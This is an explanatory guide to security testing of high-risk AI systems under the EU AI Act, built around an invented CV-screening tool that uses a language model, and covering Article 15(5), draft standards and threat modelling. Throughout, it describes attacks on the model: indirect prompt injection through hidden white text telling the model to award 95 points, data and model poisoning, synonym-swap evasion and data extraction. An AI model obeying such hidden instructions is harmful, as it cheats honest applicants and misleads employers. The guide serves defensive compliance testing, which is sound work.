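# Security testing of a high-risk AI system before EU conformity assessment

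## What does EU law require before a high-risk AI system goes on the market?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most systems alone, and sets detailed product rules for "high-risk" systems. The provider of a high-risk system is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must show that it meets the rules through a procedure called conformity assessment. One of the security requirements is that the system must withstand attempts to manipulate it. Providers check this through security testing, largely by attacking the system under controlled conditions and recording what happens.

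In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and changed parts of the assessment procedure. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July, and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date the Parliament and the Council adopted it. That date cannot be right and is probably a slip for 29 June, since the Official Journal records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

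The running example is an invented CV-screening system. Applicants upload their CVs as PDF files. A program called a parser extracts the text and passes it to a language model, which scores each CV from 0 to 100. A recruiter then sees the 20 CVs with the highest scores.

### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The Digital Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. It excludes software that serves only convenience, user assistance, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless the software's failure would endanger health and safety.

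The Act's security requirement applies directly to products covered by Section A of Annex I, but to those covered by Section B only through the relevant product law. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the maker of an AI safety component for an industrial press will find the applicable requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

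The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The CV-screening example falls under point 4(a), on recruitment. The wording of that point, as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, includes systems "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which covers a tool that scores CVs. The firm nevertheless tells clients that the HR tools they ask about are generally not high-risk.

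The tool is apparently still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Employment* page of worked examples describes a very similar tool, which compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and a "top 5" list. The Commission classes that tool as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. By contrast, a system that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is not high-risk, under an exception in Article 6(3) for narrow procedural tasks. The provider in the example could probably use that exception if it dropped the language model and kept the parser.

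These worked examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to *AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, the guidelines are not strictly binding but will probably influence how regulators read the Act. Their legal status matters little for CV scoring, since the text of Annex III is clear enough without them.

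### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph sets out the security requirement in three sentences, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Most of what a provider has to test depends on how one interprets those sentences.

Under the first sentence, a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act does not define an unauthorised third party, but the term clearly covers a stranger who breaks into the provider's servers. A harder case is an applicant who is allowed to upload a CV and hides a line of white text in it, instructing the language model to award 95 points. The sensible reading is that she is unauthorised, because her permission to submit a CV does not extend to manipulating the score.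 A narrower reading would exclude anyone with a login, and with them the most likely attack on this system. The provider would still have to deal with her, since Article 9 separately requires it to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is less clear whether the sentence covers insiders, since a recruiter who tampers with scores at work is not obviously a third party, though a careful provider would include that case anyway.

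The vulnerabilities in question are those of the whole system, not just the model. This is the central point of *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the draft law by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The report argued that methods for securing AI models have limits, but that a provider may still comply if other measures around the model reduce the risk. In the CV example, a parser that discards invisible text might make up for a model that follows instructions hidden in that text. The report also conceded that this will not always work, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI techniques may be unable to comply at all, which is a reason to test early.

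A provider that licenses its language model from an outside supplier needs the supplier's help to test it. Under Article 25(4), as amended, the two must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and assistance the supplier will give so that the provider can meet its obligations.

The second sentence requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no numerical level. Setting the pass marks therefore involves deciding what counts as appropriate. At the planning stage, the provider already has to know its risks before it can argue that its measures fit them.

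The third sentence deals with weaknesses specific to AI. The provider's measures must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The Act doesn't define these five verbs, but here is one plausible reading for the CV system. Stripping hidden text from a file before scoring prevents an attack. Comparing the extracted text with what a person would see on the page detects one. Holding back the suspicious CV and alerting staff is a response. Repairing the parser and rescoring the applicants who lost places resolves the matter. To "control for" an attack presumably means to limit the damage from attacks that get through, for instance by having the recruiter also read a random sample of CVs from below the top 20. The distinctions matter to a tester because a system can do well on one verb and badly on another. For example, a filter may block most attacks but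 leave the rest undetected.

The same sentence lists the attacks and weaknesses that the measures should address:

- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, for example by planting past CVs with false hiring outcomes so that the model learns to favour a certain phrase.
- Model poisoning is tampering with a model or a pre-trained component, such as a downloaded language model that someone has altered before the provider builds on it.
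- An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model makes a mistake, and using one is called evasion. An applicant might swap a few words for near-synonyms that happen to raise the score.
- A confidentiality attack extracts or infers training data, model parameters or hidden instructions, for example the personal details of earlier applicants.
- A model flaw is a weakness in the model itself that an attacker can exploit, such as a habit of rewarding CVs that repeat the job advertisement word for word.

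The list includes model flaws, which are not attacks, and confidentiality attacks, which need not alter anything, although the first sentence covers only attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. It omits prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an input so that a language model follows them against its intended use. The applicant who put white text in the CV was doing this. The injection is called indirect when, as in that example, the instructions are in a document or other data that the model reads. The omission makes little practical difference, because a hidden instruction is an input designed to make the model err, which is how the Act describes evasion, and it is in any case an attempt to alter an output. A provider that left prompt injection out of its tests because the Act does not use the term would find that hard to justify.

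### How errors and faults differ from attacks

Paragraph 4 of the same article sets a similar but separate requirement. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The paragraph lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operations.

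Paragraph 4 covers failures that nobody is trying to cause. If an honest applicant uses a two-column layout and the parser scrambles it, the wrong score falls under paragraph 4. If another applicant works out which layout makes the parser skip his employment gaps and uses it for that reason, the failure falls under paragraph 5, even though the component and the symptom may be the same.

Testing for errors is different from testing for attacks. A provider can measure how often the system makes errors by running it on a representative sample of CVs. A low error rate on ordinary CVs is poor evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the one layout in ten thousand that works and then uses it every time. Machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to adversarial examples as "robustness", while the Act puts it under cybersecurity. A test report headed "robustness" may therefore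 contain evidence for the Act's robustness requirement, its cybersecurity requirement, or both.

### Where the duty to test comes from

Article 15 sets the requirement but does not mention tests. The duty to test is in Article 9, on risk management, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the version in force since 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 6, providers must test high-risk systems to find the most suitable risk management measures, and the testing must ensure that the systems comply with "the requirements set out in this Section". Paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions. Under paragraph 8, tests may take place at any point in development but must be done before the system goes on the market or into service. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

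For the CV system, this means the provider must write down the pass mark before testing. In an invented example, a provider might decide that hidden text may lift an unqualified applicant into the top 20 in at most 1 of 200 attempts. It may not choose a limit of 10 after running the attack and seeing 6 successes in 200. The Act does not set any figures.

Nowhere in Article 9 or Article 15 does the phrase "adversarial testing" appear. The Act uses it for a different group, the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general models, whose failures could spread widely. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page shows, these companies must conduct and document adversarial testing of their models. For high-risk systems the need for attack testing is an inference, and it runs like this:

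1. Testing must ensure that a high-risk system complies with the requirements of its Section of the Act (Article 9(6)).
2. Article 15 belongs to that Section, so the testing has to cover Article 15(5).
3. Article 15(5) requires resilience against deliberate attempts to exploit vulnerabilities.
4. Tests with ordinary inputs cannot establish that resilience, because attackers choose inputs that ordinary use rarely produces.
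5. So at least some of the tests must be attacks.

The first three steps follow the text closely. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus also supports them, as it lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

A provider could dispute the last two by arguing that legislators used the phrase "adversarial testing" in Article 55, so they must have left it out of Article 9 deliberately. This is not very persuasive, because Article 9 names no other testing method either, apart from optional real-world tests, and it would be odd to conclude that it requires none of them. A better objection is that attacks are not the only source of evidence. If the parser is supposed to reject files above a certain size, an engineer can settle much of the question by reading the code. That objection is fair, and it narrows the conclusion. But there is no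 obvious substitute for trying attacks on the language model, because no one can tell from its parameters how it will treat a hidden instruction in a CV.

A provider therefore needs attack tests wherever inspection cannot settle the matter. This inference does not specify, as a testing standard would, which attacks to run, how many times, or with how much skill and effort.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market entry from the Act's scope, except for testing in real-world conditions (see the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act therefore does not regulate a provider's laboratory attacks on its own system, but under Article 9 the provider still cannot lawfully market the system without having tested it. Other EU law also applies in the laboratory, including data protection law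 if the provider uses real applicants' CVs in the attacks.

### Who carries out the assessment

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. In internal control (Annex VI), the provider itself verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process matches what it has documented. In the Annex VII procedure, a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated for the purpose, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation.

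According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the choice depends on the system's use. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III must follow internal control. Recruitment is point 4, so no outsider looks at the CV system's attack tests before the product goes on sale. The provider picks the attacks, sets the pass mark, runs the tests and judges the results. The Commission can move these uses to the notified-body procedure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Until it does, the quality of security testing in recruitment depends heavily on the provider's conscience and the prospect of later inspection.

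Biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III) are the exception. Their providers may choose between the two procedures only if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European standards cited in the Official Journal, or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Providers must use a notified body if neither exists or if they have applied a standard only in part. If the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, they must use a notified body for the restricted part. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. The choice is mostly theoretical at present because, according to the European Parliament's briefing, the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems that had appeared by October 2026 concerned quality management, and the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was unfinished.

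Products under Section A of Annex I follow a third path. Under the amended Article 43(3), the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. The maker of an AI-equipped medical device, for example, goes through one procedure. Notified bodies under the product laws may assess the AI requirements if their existing notification shows that they meet certain conditions of the AI Act, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission's page for Article 43 still showed the old paragraph 3 after the amendment, so the Official Journal is the text to use.

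Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party conformity assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A missing cybersecurity standard would therefore rule out this option unless common specifications filled the gap. Where a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the product law's procedure takes precedence.

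The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for pre-market assessments and tests of certain high-risk systems that need a third-party assessment. Under the new Article 75(1e), these are, with some exceptions, systems whose provider or corporate group also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider. In practice, this will mostly concern biometric systems. A company that built its CV screener on its own general-purpose model would come under the AI Office's supervision, but it would still carry out its own assessment, because recruitment systems need no third-party assessment.

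The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the language model in the CV system would very likely qualify, because the old attack results came from the previous model.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems, including the CV screener, from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU legislators postponed it because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

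Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, lawfully selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore launch the CV screener in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without ever testing it under Article 9. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, though, and a significant design change would subject the screener to the full requirements, including conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

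## Which standards and certificates can a provider rely on?

Like most EU product laws since 1985, the AI Act sets "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained in February 2026 that it asks a European standards organisation to write a standard, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard cited there gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

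Article 40(1) of the Act limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that the cited standard covers. A standard on record-keeping, for example, creates no presumption that a system meets the Act's requirements on resistance to attack.

Standards are voluntary, but a provider that complies without one has to argue from the text of the Act. Annex IV requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standards to describe in detail how its system meets the requirements, and to list any other standards or specifications it used. For the CV-screening system, the provider would have to explain why its choice of attacks, the effort it put into them and its pass marks were "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". An inspector could dispute any of these. Recruitment providers assess their own systems with or without a standard, so for them the presumption of conformity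 matters mainly if an authority inspects the system later.

### Where the standards stand

The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first requested standards from them in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to be cited in the Official Journal. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has clauses on staff competence, verification and validation, suppliers, changes to AI systems and serious incidents. These correspond to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, including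 written procedures for testing. EN 18286 can therefore help a provider show that it has a systematic process for planning and repeating security tests, but not that the system passes them. For example, a company could follow the standard fully and still sell a CV screener that applicants can manipulate by adding a line of white text to their CVs.

The standard that would help with Article 15(5) is the draft prEN 18282. It went to public enquiry, when national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the due date as 27 August 2025, so the draft was more than eight months late. The German enquiry closed on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by DIN, the German standards body. The standard was still unfinished in October.

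The catalogue's forecast publication date for prEN 18282, 12 January 2027, looks optimistic. EN 18286 took about eight months from the start of its enquiry to the close of the final vote, and about twelve to its citation. At the same pace, the vote on prEN 18282 would close in January 2027 and its citation would follow in May, about seven months before the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. This estimate rests on a single precedent, and a security standard may well attract more objections than one on quality management. A provider planning its tests now should assume it may have to finish them without a cited standard.

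### What the draft cybersecurity standard contains

CEN has published the contents list, introduction and definitions of prEN 18282. The main clauses form a chain, which the table below illustrates with the CV-screening system. The examples are invented and do not come from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | Example in the CV-screening system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Framework linking threats, vulnerabilities and measures | One register connects each attack to a weakness and a remedy |
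| 6 | Relevant circumstances, including assets | Anyone can upload a CV; the assets include the scores and applicants' data |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | The model may treat text in a CV as an instruction |
| 8 | Threats | An applicant hides an instruction in white text |
| 9 | Risks and their acceptance | Qualified applicants lose places in the top 20 |
| 10 | Measures | The parser removes invisible text |
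| 11 | Verification and testing | Testers upload CVs with hidden text and compare the scores |
| 12 | Documentation | The provider records the risk, the measure and the test result |

Clause 10 closely follows the third sentence of Article 15(5). For each of the five attacks and weaknesses listed there, it has a subclause on each of the five verbs from "prevent" to "control". A further subclause covers threats to generative models, including language models. That subclause seems to be about a page long, which is little guidance on the component the CV system relies on most.

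Clause 11 has separate headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and "composite and red-team testing". A red team is a group of people who play the attacker, usually against the whole system. The subclauses on adversarial testing cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what the attacker is assumed to know. Another subclause covers "life cycle triggers", presumably events such as a model update that call for new tests. The clause ends with acceptance criteria.

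These headings support the inference that high-risk systems need attack tests, but the support is limited because a committee's draft cannot settle what a law means. Judging by the page numbers, clause 11 is about three pages long, so it is unlikely to contain a worked procedure for each kind of attack. Even after the standard is final, providers will probably have to take their methods from the research literature and other technical guidance.

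The definitions fill some gaps in the Act:

- A "control" is a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. This supports reading "control for" in Article 15(5) as damage limitation.
- The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act never mentions. Its notes on the indirect form refer to instructions that arrive through documents, so the white text in the CV fits well.
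- Data poisoning includes tampering with data that the system retrieves or uses while running. The Act refers only to the training data set.
- An adversarial example contains a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input. A CV rewritten from top to bottom to please the model might fall outside that definition, but it would probably still count as "model evasion", which the draft defines more broadly.

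### What the draft leaves out

The draft covers only AI-specific security. Its introduction states that conventional cybersecurity requirements for the surrounding IT still apply "but are outside the scope of this document". Article 15(5) is broader because it concerns the vulnerabilities of the whole system.

In the CV example, the parser can have both ordinary and AI-specific weaknesses. If a malformed PDF lets an attacker run code on the provider's server, that is an ordinary software flaw. If the parser passes invisible text to the language model, the weakness is at least partly AI-specific. Someone who steals an administrator's password and edits the scores has not attacked the model, but has still altered the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, which Article 15(5) covers. A provider that fully followed the finished standard would therefore still need separate evidence of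 its system's ordinary IT security. Annex ZA of the draft is meant to map the standard to the Act's requirements, so its final version is the best starting point for anyone relying on the presumption.

The introduction also lets a provider use other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in its technical documentation. This is sensible, because some providers cannot run some tests. For example, a company that rents its language model over the internet may have no access to the model's parameters, so it cannot run attacks that use them to calculate which words to change. It could instead send many altered CVs and observe the scores.

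The difficulty is who judges the justification. For biometric systems it may be a notified body, but for a CV screener it is the provider itself. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. How objective they are will depend on how freely providers can replace a demanding test with an easier one.

### The dispute over how JTC 21 works

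In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated the writing of these rules and that the experts' affiliations were secret. It filed the complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission pointed to its own supervision. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. The Commission also said it could not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard met the legal requirements. Its digital department had earlier told the complainant that it did not directly receive the committee's agendas and minutes and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

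The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her April letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether the same applied to minutes and lists of participants.

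The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her decision is summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly by early December.

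A provider may be unable to find out why the committee chose a particular rule, such as one on what an attacker should be assumed to know. That makes it harder to argue that an alternative serves the same purpose. The regulation that governs the whole standard-setting process may also change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed a Commission proposal to replace it.

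### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another route to Article 15 runs through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. This law sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under its Article 12(1), a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies all of these conditions:

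1. The product meets the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement of compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act as Article 42(3). According to Recital 19, this was done to make the rule more visible, and the relationship between the two laws should not change. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15 still apply separately.

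The rule may let a manufacturer who satisfies a general product-security law ignore poisoning and evasion, depending on how far that law's general requirements reach. Part I requires products to protect the integrity of the data, programs and settings they store or process. That would cover an intruder who replaces the model file on an employer's server. It fits poisoned training data less well, because the tampering may happen long before the product exists, in a data set the provider downloaded.

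The detailed requirements fit evasion even less well. An applicant who swaps a few words for near-synonyms has not bypassed a login, changed any stored data or used a software bug in the ordinary sense. The best basis for covering evasion is the general duty in Part I to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The general requirements therefore cover these attacks, but only through the risk assessment, and they contain no method for testing them.

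Article 42(3) may save a manufacturer from making the same case twice under two laws, but it is unlikely to remove the need for attack tests. The declaration of conformity must demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. Article 15 names poisoning and adversarial examples, so a manufacturer can hardly demonstrate that protection without evidence on both, where they are relevant to the system. Recital 19 supports this reading, since it limits the effect to requirements that the declaration covers.

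Many providers cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover their systems. The Act applies if employers install the CV screener on their own computers, but probably not if the screener exists only as a website, because the Act covers remote processing only where it forms part of a product. Medical devices are also outside its scope.

Timing is also a problem, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems. A CV screener launched between those dates would have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act applied, and it is doubtful whether its provider could already use a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act. The gap is too short to matter much commercially, but it means that a provider cannot finish its Cyber Resilience Act work first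 and then take its time building on it. Supporting standards have only begun to appear; the first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The order causes no difficulty for Annex I systems, whose date is 2 August 2028.

### Security certificates and product laws

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881. That Act allows the EU to create certification schemes for IT products, services and processes. The presumption applies only if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference, and only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

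That last limit matters most. The first EU scheme, EUCC, has operated since February 2025. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method in which evaluators check a product against a "security target", a document setting out the security functions claimed for it. If the security target for a CV screener covered logins and encryption but not manipulated CVs, the certificate would provide no useful evidence about evasion. Many software companies also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. These fall outside Article 42(2) because they do not come from an EU scheme, but they may be useful evidence about the ordinary IT security that prEN 18282 leaves out.

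The Digital Omnibus added a different kind of relief in Article 2(13). It allows specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 to be limited where a product law in Section A of Annex I protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission, rather than the provider, must specify the systems, the duties and the extent of the relief in delegated acts due by 2 August 2027. The CV screener cannot benefit, because Article 2(13) covers only systems that are high-risk through Annex I.

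The maker of an AI-equipped medical device might benefit, since EU medical device law already requires IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. It is debatable whether this protects patients as well as Article 15(5) does, because a rule about unauthorised access does little against a subtly altered scan that arrives through the normal channel. Until the Commission adopts the delegated acts, the maker should plan to test for such attacks.

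Standards may eventually also help manufacturers whose products fall under both the AI Act and a product law listed in its Annex I. The amended Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to request standards or similar documents that support compliance with both together. In the meantime, machinery manufacturers may rely on standards cited under the AI Act, so far as these cover the matching requirements in the Machinery Regulation.

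### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, the official European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, published a European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, in December 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and is based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover every stage from secure design to the end of a system's life.

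One principle requires developers to put every model and system they release through a security assessment that includes tests. The organisations that operate a system must also test it before deployment, with the developer's support. In the CV example, the provider would be the developer and the employer would usually be the operator. The standard recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills. It also recommends that developers share their findings with operators and check whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct its training data or gain unintended influence over the system. An applicant who hides an instruction is seeking that kind of influence. These provisions require testing and indicate roughly what to test for, but they do not specify a number of attempts or a tolerable success rate.

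The companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether an organisation meets EN 304 223. It could help a provider organise an internal audit, but a favourable result would be evidence of conformity with that standard, not with the AI Act.

Following either document gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. "EN" means only that a text is a European Standard. To count as harmonised, a standard must be written in response to a request from the Commission, and the Commission addressed its request on high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. The presumption also requires a citation in the Official Journal under the AI Act, and EN 304 223 has not been cited. A provider that has no cited security standard to apply can still list EN 304 223 under Annex IV among the other standards it applied. An inspector may reasonably give that some weight as evidence that the provider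 followed recognised practice, but the provider must still show that its tests were adequate for its system.

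## How are attack scenarios chosen?

A provider cannot try every possible attack, so it has to turn a description of its system into a list of tests that it has the resources to run and can justify to an inspector. Security engineers call this threat modelling. ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to analyse threats to their systems and to review that analysis whenever they add or change a configuration option.

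The result is a set of attack scenarios, each specifying the attacker, their aim, knowledge, access and effort, the interface they use, and the harm they cause. Each scenario needs enough detail for testers to tell whether a test has covered it. For example, "An applicant might cheat" is too vague, but "An applicant who knows only that a language model reads the CVs spends ten minutes adding hidden text to reach the top 20" is specific enough to test.

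The AI Exchange is a guidance site run by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Its *AI security testing* lists six steps: define the scope, understand the system, identify threats, develop scenarios, run the tests and assess the risks. Assessing risk last suits a consultant who reports on flaws, but a provider under the AI Act also needs an initial rating of harm before testing, to choose which tests to run. Clauses 6 to 9 of the draft standard prEN 18282 follow that order.

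### Drawing the system

The provider starts by drawing the path of the data. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, present a compliance checklist that researchers developed with an Italian bank. They divide a recruitment system into parsing, conversion of the text into numbers, scoring, shortlisting and the recruiter's decision. The CV-screening example is slightly different, and it now needs a feedback step as well:

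1. An applicant uploads a PDF on a public page.
2. The parser extracts the text.
3. The system combines that text with the provider's scoring instructions and the job description, and sends everything to the language model.
4. The model returns a score, and the system ranks the applicants.
5. A recruiter sees the top 20 and marks each one as suitable or unsuitable.
6. Every few months, the provider uses those marks to retrain the model.

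The drawing shows where people outside the provider's control can supply input or obtain output: the upload page, the job description, the recruiter's screen and the suitability marks. Step 3 needs particular attention. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel.

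The next step is to list the assets, meaning the things worth attacking or protecting. ETSI's standard requires an inventory that includes the connections between them. For the CV system, the inventory would contain the scores, the applicants' documents, the scoring instructions, the model, the recruiters' marks and the logs. The drawing should also show unused functions. ETSI gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. If the CV model can also read images, an applicant might hide an instruction in a photograph, unless the parser passes on only text.

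### Who counts as an attacker?

NIST groups attackers' aims into four categories: disrupting a service, making it produce wrong results, extracting information, and getting around restrictions on what a generative model will produce. The last hardly matters for a CV screener that only returns a number. Attackers with the other three aims could include applicants who want a better score, criminals who want applicants' data, a recruiter who wants to favour one group, and an employer who wants to know whether an employee has applied for jobs elsewhere.

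Most of these people have permission to use some part of the system, but Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties". The Act's list of attacks supports treating an applicant who manipulates her score as unauthorised, even though she is allowed to upload a CV. The list includes adversarial examples, which are usually submitted through the normal input channel by someone entitled to use it. If that entitlement made the sender "authorised", the reference to adversarial examples would cover almost nothing.

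Other texts support this reading. The definition of an attack in prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, includes "unauthorized use" of an asset, so an act can be an attack even if the person has a general right to use the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as covering users as well as third parties who deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards. Recital 76 of the Act is less helpful because it uses "malicious" instead of "unauthorised", and an applicant who copies a trick from social media may be desperate and mean no harm. The provider can reduce the doubt by using the upload page's terms to ban hidden text and instructions to the software. The ban will not stop everyone, so the test is still needed.

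Tailoring a CV is a harder case, since career advisers tell everyone to do it. Suppose an applicant changes "looked after a team of six" to "managed six direct reports", and her score rises from 71 to 84. It seems harsh to call her an attacker, because she has not lied or hidden anything. But the system has made a mistake, because her qualifications have not changed.

A workable test is whether an applicant's edit would change what a competent recruiter learns about her. By this test, the score should rise if she adds a skill that she has but forgot to mention, but not if she swaps synonyms. An invented degree is ordinary fraud, which the employer can catch by checking certificates, and no change to the model would help much.

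The tester does not need to know the applicant's motive, because the same pair of CVs reveals the weakness either way. The provider needs to write down in advance which changes should affect a score, since good phrasing is arguably a qualification for a copywriting job. Motive matters more when the provider chooses a remedy. A filter that rejected CVs for looking "optimised" would penalise people for following normal career advice, so it would be better to fix the model.

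Insiders fit the words "third party" least well. A recruiter who falsifies his marks has a login but works for the employer, so he is an outsider to the provider, unlike the provider's own engineer. The third sentence of Article 15(5), which lists data poisoning, does not repeat the words "unauthorised third parties". This is some reason to include both the recruiter and the engineer, but the sentence seems to elaborate on the first one, which does contain those words. Punzi and colleagues' questions cover internal and external attackers, as well as tampering by authorised staff.

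Whether insiders count as attackers makes little difference to the test list. An outsider who steals the recruiter's password can do whatever the recruiter can, so the provider has to test for false marks either way. Attack tests on the model add little against the engineer, who can replace the model file and doesn't need to trick the model. The measures to check against the engineer are access controls, logs and a second person's approval for changes.

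### How much should the attacker know?

NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's design and training data. A "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing and uses the interfaces open to normal users. A "grey-box" attacker's knowledge falls anywhere in between.

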